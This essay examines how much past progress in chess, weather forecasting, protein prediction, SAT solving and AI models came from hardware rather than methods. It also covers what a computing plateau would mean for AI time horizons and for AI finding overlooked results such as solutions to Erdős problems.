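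Performance on some tasks reaches its maximum before hardware stops improving. When Neumann and Gros trained programs of different sizes to play Connect Four, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of program size until the programs were within ten points of perfect play. The ratings then levelled off because perfect play cannot be improved. Someone who saw only the ratings might have mistaken this ceiling for a limit on what larger programs can do.

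Weather is a fairer test of the rule because people care about degrees directly. Even for weather, the data can't establish the exact shape of the curve. The study also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 8% instead of by a fixed third of a degree. This explains 92% of the variation, against 94% for the logarithmic rule. The two curves are nearly the same over the range of the data but diverge beyond it. After another millionfold increase, the logarithmic rule predicts an error of about 1.0 °F and the power law about 1.8 °F. The logarithmic rule can't hold indefinitely, because with enough computing power it would predict an error below zero.

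### How much of the improvement came from computing power

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in the five fields, with Go the lowest and three-day weather forecasts the highest. These percentages are values of R², which measures how closely data points follow a fitted line. R² ranges from 0%, where the line doesn't help predict performance, to 100%, where every point lies on the line.

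When two quantities both rise over time, a high R² is weak evidence that one causes the other. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the year alone explains 98% of the variation in its logarithm. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as weather satellites or the equations in the models, would track the accuracy of forecasts nearly as well. R² also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Chess and Go have almost the same slope, but the Go programs lie much further from their line, perhaps partly because a new search method suddenly made them stronger in 2006.

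One standard check is to compare changes in computing power and performance instead of their levels. If more computing power quickly improves performance, the largest increases in power should coincide with the largest increases in performance.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase, from levels | Gain per tenfold increase, from changes | Variation explained, from changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points | 93 points | 3% |
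| Go | 246 points | 209 points | 24% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33 °F | 0.21 °F | 37% |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points | 7.5 points | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points | 22 percentage points | 18% |

The estimated gain shrinks in every field except proteins, where the test uses only four changes. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the link between the changes is not statistically significant. The larger estimates could still be right, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine and the test misses delayed benefits. But the data alone can't support the claim that computing power caused most of the improvement.

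The study relies mainly on a different argument for causation. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, its scientists let a forecast run for longer than usual on the old one and check whether the result improves. The owners of these systems also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which they would be unlikely to do if it were useless. These are good reasons to believe that computing power helps, but they don't show how much of the total improvement it produced. Running today's forecasting model for twice as long doesn't show how well the 1972 model would do on a modern supercomputer. The study also counts the changes in method needed to use more computing power as part of computing power's contribution.

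### Old programs on new machines

Running programs from one period on the machines of another avoids much of this problem. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for such experiments in chess. He wanted to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third makes it hard to divide the credit between hardware and software.

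In *Measuring hardware overhang*, an online forum contributor who writes as hippke had already limited how many positions the modern chess program Stockfish 8 could examine and converted those limits into the speeds of old computers. He estimated that the program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC processor. IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to reach that level in 1997.

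A year later, hippke (2021) ran the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, playing Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, on a modern server against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. On a Pentium of its time, Rebel was rated 2,415, or 1,215 points below Stockfish 13 on a modern machine. About 200 times as much computing per move raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, which closed 23% of the gap, and the software accounted for the other 77%.

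At the rate in the five-field study, 200 times as much computing power should have added 557 points, but Rebel gained only about half of that. The line through sixty years of chess programs is therefore steeper than the gains any one program gets from more computing power. In the discussion of Christiano's question, hippke wrote that doubling a program's computing power adds about 300 points when it has very little, but only about 30 after some ten more doublings. Each program gains less from each successive doubling, and chess kept improving in a straight line because programmers kept writing new programs for the new machines.

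Hardware accounts for a larger share of the improvement over shorter periods. Between Stockfish 3 in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at chess. The faster processor closed 189 points of the 379-point gap between the two versions, or half. But when versions of Stockfish play only each other, the gap is 631 points and the hardware's share drops to 30%. The software's share also grows with the length of the period, because extra computing power adds fewer and fewer points, so hippke advises against quoting any fixed percentage.

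Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the most complete experiment of this kind. A SAT solver tries to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks like checking circuits. The researchers ran three old solvers and three new ones on the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes per problem, on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

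| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

With twenty years of better hardware, the old solvers could solve 27 more problems. With twenty years of better software, the old computer could solve 41 more. Together, the two improvements added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The remaining 70 problems needed both, so hardware's share of the improvement is 20% if the hardware improves first and 70% if the software does. A study that compares performance with computing power over time, as the five-field study did, tends to attribute the shared part to computing power.

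Some solvers gained much more from the newer computer than others. Grasp, the oldest, solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and 76 on the 2019 one, while siege went from 37 to 93. MapleSat was the best of the new solvers on the 2019 computer but the worst of them on the 1999 one. Fichte and his co-authors suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines, which is the adaptation that Christiano wanted to measure.

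Every solver in the experiment used one processor core and at most 512 megabytes of memory, so the modern computer could not use most of its advantages. Developers had also long used this collection of problems to tune their solvers, which favors the newer ones. The new solvers on the new computer came close to solving all 200 problems, so a harder set might have revealed a larger gain from combining the two.

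These results suggest that if computers had stopped improving in 1999, SAT solvers would still have improved, but about 30% as much as they did. The true figure could be higher, because no one in 2019 was writing solvers for 1999 computers, and programmers limited to those machines would have tried harder to suit them. It could also be lower, because developers used faster computers to test their ideas for the new solvers. Vinge's rule sets a ceiling for each level of hardware, and the solvers of 1999 were clearly well below the ceiling for 1999 hardware.

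### Learned models of weather and proteins

Neural networks have greatly reduced the computing needed to make a weather forecast. A physics-based model solves equations for every box of air each time it makes a forecast. A neural network trains on decades of past weather to predict the next few hours from the current state of the atmosphere. It then uses each prediction as the input for the next. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026) reports that models such as FourCastNet approached the accuracy of physics-based forecasts 10 to 14 days ahead while running orders of magnitude faster.

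If a learned model needed a hundredth of the computing power for an equally good forecast, the saving would equal about twelve years of growth in NOAA's computers. Learned models are fast partly because they run on AI chips, not only because they do less arithmetic, so judging by speed alone would exaggerate the saving. Both k and the starting point of the line depend on the method, and anyone who extended the line from 1972 to 2017 would have missed the change.

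Much of the computing has moved from forecasting to training. A weather agency trains a model once and can then run it many times. This is useful because agencies often repeat a forecast 50 to 100 times with slightly different starting conditions to find out how certain it is. The usual training dataset, ERA5, depends on older methods because it uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between past observations.

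Learned weather models also have diminishing returns. Researchers are now measuring how the models' errors fall as training grows, as others have done for language models. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) finds that additional computing power for training is better used mainly for more data than for a larger network. Much of the early work measured errors only one step ahead. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) examines forecasts of many steps. Errors build up over those steps, so a gain in the first few hours may not carry over to the following week.

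Protein prediction shows more clearly how much the method matters. A protein of moderate size might have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. Even if faster hardware let a computer check a trillion shapes in each step instead of one, trying them all would take 10²⁸⁸ steps. AlphaFold avoids this search by learning from structures that laboratories have already measured. Two of the five programs in the protein regression are versions of AlphaFold, so the figure of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power combines the effects of more computing and a new method.

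The same study also tests the effect of computing power alone. The group behind Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, gave one program more and more computing power without changing it. In the results table, each tenfold increase added only 0.3 to 0.8 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the difficulty of the protein. The study's text gives the gains as 3% to 8%, which doesn't match the table. If the table is right, computing power alone gave about a tenth of the gain that the comparison between programs suggests.

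Better methods often need better hardware first. In the discussion of Christiano's question, one commenter pointed out that KataGo, a Go program with a neural network, plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core, even when it barely looks ahead. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. The commenter still credited most of the improvement to hardware, because nobody could have trained such a large network on the computers of twenty years earlier. If hardware plateaued, people could keep using the models they had already trained, but it would be much harder to get a thousand times as much computing when discovering a new method required it.

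## AI models and a slowdown in computing power

A hardware plateau would matter a great deal to the developers of AI models, who for a decade have increased the computing power behind their largest models about fourfold every year. Hardware alone has never improved that fast. Developers also spent more money each year and found methods that need less calculation. A plateau would end one of these three sources of growth, and its effect on AI depends on how well the other two would continue without it.

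### Three sources of growth

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates each source of growth from the trends of the past decade. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, or calculation, as it did a year earlier. Investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute, has the same effect as tripling the hardware every year. Together, the three sources multiply "effective compute" by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10 to be cautious.

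| Source | Growth per year | Growth of the total without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.5-fold | 7.5-fold |
| More spending | 2.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 3-fold | 3.75-fold |

The table uses the unrounded total. With the rounded total of 10-fold a year, growth would fall to about 6.7-fold a year if hardware stopped improving and nothing else changed. A thousandfold increase would take about three years and eight months instead of three years. After ten years, developers would have a 58th of the effective compute they would otherwise have had, but still over 100 million times as much as at the start.

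Hardware contributes the least of the three, and its share may be even smaller, since one estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite puts recent algorithmic progress at sixfold a year. The figure for spending is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's data on all AI chips sold since 2024 imply growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. The higher figure covers a decade that began when AI budgets were small and easy to multiply.

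### How long spending can keep rising

Compute per dollar is a better measure of a hardware plateau than total compute, which can keep growing through higher spending even after hardware stops improving. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar was still growing by about 49% a year at the end of 2025, so spending was not hiding a plateau then.

Falling prices could also hide a slowdown in hardware. If competition cut the gross margin on AI processors from about 75% to 50%, the price would halve and a dollar would buy twice as much compute without any technical improvement. At the recent pace, that doubling would take 1.7 years of progress.

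Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. An industry that started with 1% of the world's income would need nearly all of it after five years. TrendForce already forecasts slower growth for the large cloud companies, with capital spending rising 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If spending grew by 50% a year while hardware and algorithms kept improving at their current rates, effective compute would grow 6.75-fold a year. That is less than the 7.5-fold growth in the table for a complete halt in hardware, so a moderate slowdown in spending could slow the growth of effective compute as much as a hardware plateau would.

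Some of the money also buys no extra processing power, because TrendForce's figures imply that spending on memory will leave about 9% less money for everything else in 2027 than in 2026. If each remaining dollar bought 1.5 times as much processing power as the year before, the cloud companies would add only about 36% more processing power in 2027 than they added in 2026, despite spending 50% more in total.

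Electricity is another limit. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency is improving by about 40% a year, so the electricity needed to run each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. If efficiency stopped improving, the same growth in computing power would require that electricity to grow 2.5-fold a year. After three years, a quarter's new chips would together draw almost 16 times as much power as today's, instead of almost six times. A hardware plateau would therefore be harder to offset by buying more chips, because each increase in computing power would need a proportional increase in electricity.

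Chip factories can't expand quickly either. In 2026 AI companies got more memory partly by outbidding phone and PC makers, which works only until AI takes most of the output. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's own spending projections into compute. The projected compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

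In 2026 customers wanted more chips than the factories could make, which is nearly the opposite of the weak demand that Vinge expected in 2007. This is good evidence, for now, against a plateau caused by weak demand. The strong demand also leaves chip makers dependent on a small group of buyers. If AI stopped earning enough to justify its costs, orders for the newest chips could drop within a year or two, and manufacturers would have less reason to pay for the next process node. Failed software projects never had this effect because no single kind of project bought a large enough share of the world's chips.

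### Why longer tasks should take more compute

How a slowdown would affect AI's abilities depends on what extra compute achieves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then gives AI agents the same tasks, fits a curve to each agent's success rate, and finds the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, and an agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

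Whitfill and colleagues built a model of how this trend depends on compute. They assumed that the horizon Y depends only on effective training compute, which is the training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(AC)

Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by s%. Since C and A multiply each other, their continuous growth rates add up, and

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

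Algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments need compute as well. If E is the compute spent on experiments, the model has

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

where k is a constant, λ expresses how much additional experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas are to find once the algorithms are good. Suppose that E grows steadily. If A lags behind, the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom and algorithmic progress speeds up. If A gets ahead, progress slows down. It settles at the rate where top and bottom grow equally fast:

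growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments both use compute that grows at the rate g, the result is

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, which in this model means s was constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

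Whitfill and colleagues estimated s at 0.454 and cited an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments makes it 7.7 times as long. Under Vinge's logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase would add only a fixed number of minutes.

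The figure of 6.7-fold growth is also doubtful under the model, because it assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast without better hardware. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold, its continuous growth rate is 31% lower. In the model, algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, from 3-fold to about 2.1-fold a year. Effective compute then grows about 5.4-fold a year, and the horizon's doubling time lengthens from seven months to about ten.

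### The test on Llama and Qwen

The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew steadily, so their history is weak evidence that one drives the other, as with NOAA's forecasts and computers. Whitfill and colleagues looked for better evidence in two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family should come mostly from compute.

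If s is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text, so the ratio of model size to training data varied. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 94.9%.

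The evidence is still thin, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They inferred most horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. A curve that flattens as compute grows fits the data even better, at 97.2%, so the return on compute may be shrinking. The same data imply algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, close to the usual estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

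### Delays of two to seven years

Under OpenAI's spending projections, the model moves the predicted arrival of the first AI with a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the old trend implies, and a one-week horizon at 50% about two years later. The hardest milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves on a certain date, a milestone expected one year after that date arrives one year late, and one expected four years after it arrives four years late. With the flattening curve, even the one-week horizon arrives seven years late.

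These delays come from slower growth in spending. Hardware improves at its old rate throughout the forecast, so a plateau would add to the delays. If spending levelled off as well, algorithms in the model would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year, and growth in the horizon would gradually fall towards zero.

### Small errors and long tasks

Compute can buy longer tasks at a steady rate even while ordinary test scores seem to level off. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain this with a simple calculation. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that it completes half the time:

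n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point lets it complete tasks ten times as long.

The table combines this formula with Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. It uses the number of steps as a stand-in for human working time and assumes that the algorithms stay the same.

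| Training compute | Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.00% | | 69 |
| 10 | 99.65% | 0.65 points | 196 |
| 100 | 99.88% | 0.23 points | 558 |
| 1,000 | 99.96% | 0.08 points | 1,587 |

The returns are worse than under the logarithmic rule when measured by accuracy, because the gain from each tenfold increase keeps shrinking, but much better when measured by task length. Someone who watched only a test of short questions could conclude that AI had reached a plateau while the length of the tasks it could finish was still growing at a constant percentage rate.

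A high success rate is much harder to reach than a 50% one. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 99% chance of finishing a task only if the task has one step. People who need dependable work would therefore notice a slowdown in computing power more than people who can check the result and try again.

The formula assumes constant accuracy, but Sinha and colleagues found that real models become less accurate as a task goes on. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps.

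Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation, which larger models mostly overcame. The rest came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier answers, the models made more errors at step 100, and increasing the models' size did not help. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

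"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. Their accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a related test, the researchers measured the longest list of numbers that models could add up in one go with 80% success. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If accuracy was the same at every step, it was about 99.99% per step for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 complete a task five times as long.

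Thinking uses more compute each time the model runs, but it fixed a fault that increasing model size alone did not. In a plateau, developers could therefore still lengthen the tasks models can complete by changing how they train and run them. Adding numbers is a narrow test, though, and in practical work an agent can often notice and undo a mistake, which the formula doesn't allow for. An agent that caught and fixed nine out of ten of its errors could handle tasks about ten times as long with the same accuracy per step.

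### Time horizons in late 2026

Horizons have recently grown much faster than the model of Whitfill and colleagues suggests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At this pace it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027. It would have reached that length in 2029 under the old trend and in 2033 under the slowdown forecast.

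METR needed the new tasks because its older ones had become too easy. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the older tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would be too short. This possibility remains untested.

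Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 are nearly equally easy for AI. A tenfold increase in time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth in horizons was easier than it looked, but the rise from one hour to 27 hours was entirely above the two-to-30-minute range.

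A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons derived from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would only lag about 18 months behind the benchmarks, at one doubling every 3.6 months. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. Four months is short, but if the difference in growth persists, the doubling time of 3.6 months does not apply to ordinary research work.

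Other evidence also points to an acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses data OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict text from the company's own code after their basic training. The models' log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict the text, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This measure doesn't depend on human working times, so the problems with METR's tasks can't explain the change. But the data cover only one company and one kind of text, and models trained on more code would do better on this measure without necessarily improving elsewhere.

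### Can AI researchers replace chips?

If the horizon's growth always followed compute, shortening its doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would have required compute to grow almost 15-fold a year instead of fourfold. Sales of AI chips grew far more slowly than that, though a single developer's compute can grow faster than the market for a while. Something other than compute probably contributed to the faster doubling.

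Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeds, is one possible explanation for the faster progress. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have used this method heavily. Progress did not speed up on another test, WeirdML V2, although Epoch AI had little data from before the change. Part of the gain may come from moving compute into reinforcement learning from other uses, which can raise growth only until reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute budget.

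AI systems may also have sped up research on AI. Whitfill and colleagues left this out by assuming that only experiments limit algorithmic progress, so that adding researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. In an appendix, they added human researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI made the effective research staff grow tenfold a year, the same formula would give a cut of roughly 30%. The added research labour would then soften a compute slowdown but not cancel it, since training the final model still takes compute.

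The best direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast on a combined benchmark score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

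Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, and that analysis matters most for a plateau. Faster research while compute is growing doesn't show that AI labour could make up for compute that had stopped growing.

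Past inventions give a rough idea of how much compute research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements in training methods used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind each from the original publication. About half would have been possible with no more calculation than training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, would take a single H100 about eleven hours at its peak speed. A quarter of the improvements required almost no calculation because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, though some of them needed many chips for a short test.

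If half the improvements needed so little compute, ideas and skilled labour, as well as compute, must have limited progress. But Barnett counted only published successes. Researchers may have tried dozens of methods that failed, and an idea that works in a small experiment often needs a full-scale test that uses a lot of compute. The compute used for each improvement, leaving out those that needed almost none, has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. Researchers may use more simply because they have more, in which case a plateau would do little damage to algorithmic progress. Or the discoveries that need little compute may be running out, in which case a plateau would slow progress considerably. Barnett's data can't show which is true, since he studied a period when compute was abundant, and he expects that scarcity would push researchers towards smaller experiments.

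AI researchers need chips too, so a plateau would also affect how many of them a company could run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload each year to a quarter of what it was the year before. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If hardware stopped improving but algorithms still improved threefold a year, it would cost about $1.4 million. If algorithmic progress also slowed to 2.1-fold a year, as the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies, it would cost about $10 million. Even then, the same money would buy about a hundred times as much of today's AI labour, and a company could use some of that labour to design better chips.

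## Overlooked inventions and inherited code

Two of the signs in Vinge's talks come from a shortage of human attention. Inventions go unmade because nobody notices that the pieces already exist, and old programs pile up until nobody understands them. For a long time there was no good way to test either claim. By 2026, AI systems were reading research papers and old code in bulk, and their results give some idea of how much people had overlooked and how hard inherited code is to replace.

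### The arithmetic of Edelson's law

In April 2005 Vinge warned that he might be muddling Edelson's law. His version was that if knowledge is growing exponentially, so is the number of inventions that people could make but don't. In 2007 he wrote that the number of "important insights that are not being made" is growing exponentially with time, without the condition about knowledge. That condition matters for a plateau because the 2005 version no longer applies once knowledge stops growing exponentially.

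A simple model shows why the number of overlooked inventions might grow so fast. If each invention combines two known facts, n facts give n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the facts roughly quadruples the pairs. In this made-up example, the facts double in each period while the number of researchers grows by half.

| Period | Facts | Pairs of facts | Researchers | Pairs per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
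| 0 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 150 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 7,998,000 | 225 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 31,996,000 | 338 | 95,000 |

Even if the number of researchers doubled along with the facts, each researcher's share of the pairs would still double.

The value of the pairs is the doubtful part of the model. Nearly all of them are useless, and the useful share may shrink as knowledge becomes more specialised. If that share halves whenever the number of facts doubles, the number of useful pairs only doubles, and if it drops to a quarter, the number doesn't grow at all. Nobody has measured this share, so the arithmetic makes Edelson's law plausible without proving it.

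If the model is right, a plateau would also leave many overlooked inventions. A field with a million papers has about 500 billion pairs of papers. 10,000 researchers each considering 1,000 new pairs a year would need 50,000 years to get through them all, even if nobody published another paper. Vinge expected something similar. In the most optimistic of his 2007 futures, people have thousands of years to "clean up after Edelson's law". A large stock of overlooked inventions is therefore not evidence of a plateau.

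### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The classic example of a missed connection comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, who in 1986 compared two sets of medical papers, one on Raynaud's disease and the other on fish oil. In Raynaud's, cold or stress makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes close up. The papers on it reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that constricted too readily. The papers on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less likely to constrict.

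Anyone who read both sets of papers would have seen that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. But the two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, and no one had published the idea. Swanson connected A to C without experiments, by noticing that one set of papers linked A to B and the other linked B to C. He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge", and two years later he found eleven between magnesium deficiency and migraine.

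In a 1989 trial, 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil helped patients tolerate cold for longer if they had Raynaud's alone, but not if another disease had caused it. Swanson's idea was therefore partly right, though a trial this small is only modest support.

The case shows that useful connections can go unnoticed in public view, but one success doesn't show how common they are. Noticing a connection is also only part of an invention. Swanson found this one in a library, but testing it took doctors months of work with patients and a placebo. If reading became a thousand times faster, there would be many more untested ideas, but the number of treatments might barely change. Mathematics is a better place to look for overlooked results, because a forgotten proof doesn't need a clinical trial.

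### Forgotten solutions to Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed many problems, which are scattered over decades of articles and lectures. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 685 of 1,105 as open at the end of October 2025. The solutions are scattered too, so "open" could mean only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

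In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to 10 problems on the open list. It also found significant partial progress on 10 others and helped correct a misprint in another. Old papers often state a result in different terms from the problem it answers, so a keyword search misses it, but a language model can recognise the same question in other words.

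That October an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that this was a misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found papers by people who had already solved them. Weil deleted the post. The corrected version is more interesting for Edelson's law, because it means at least ten answers had been in print while mathematicians thought the questions were open.

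*Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) refutes a conjecture for which Erdős had offered $1,000. The mathematician Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. The paper raises the question of whether other Erdős problems "were solved before they were posed".

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, describes a later project that ran an AI system on 700 conjectures marked as open and had experts check its output. The project settled 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding existing ones.

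The survey also counts entries in a public record of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to June 2026. In 57 entries, an AI system solved a problem with little human help and nobody had identified comparable earlier work. In another 24, an AI system did the same, but someone later found comparable work in the literature. So related work already existed in about three of every ten cases that first looked new. That share may rise if people find earlier work for the other 57. The older papers may not have solved the problems completely.

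Many other problems had no published solution but were easy once somebody tried. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a collection of the hardest ones still open, many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website made them popular. These are closer to what Edelson had in mind, because the methods were available and nobody had applied them.

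The collection names three exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and believed the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an AI proved him wrong. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Bloom explains that a solver had to seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, and had to know class field theory, a branch of number theory, well enough to see that existing results would finish the argument. Bloom had put the problem on a list of his top ten a month earlier and had not expected an answer so soon.

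This resembles Swanson's case, with number theory and geometry in place of the two sets of medical papers. It also shows why such connections can stay hidden for decades. If one mathematician in a hundred was willing to work against Erdős's guess, and one in a hundred knew the number theory, and the two traits were unrelated, only one in 10,000 had both. An AI trained on both fields could look for the connection without one of those few mathematicians.

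### Can anyone count missed inventions?

For a fixed list of questions, we should be able to estimate how many forgotten answers remain with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two searchers independently check the list for published solutions. The first finds 10 and the second finds 8, including 4 that the first also found. The second searcher has therefore found 40% of the first one's solutions. If her 8 are also 40% of all the published solutions, the total is 20.

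The published searches don't allow this calculation, because Bloom updated his list as solutions turned up and later searchers started from the new version. Two AI systems would also tend to find the same easy cases, which would make the estimate too low. But someone could run the test properly by giving several searchers the same old copy of the list.

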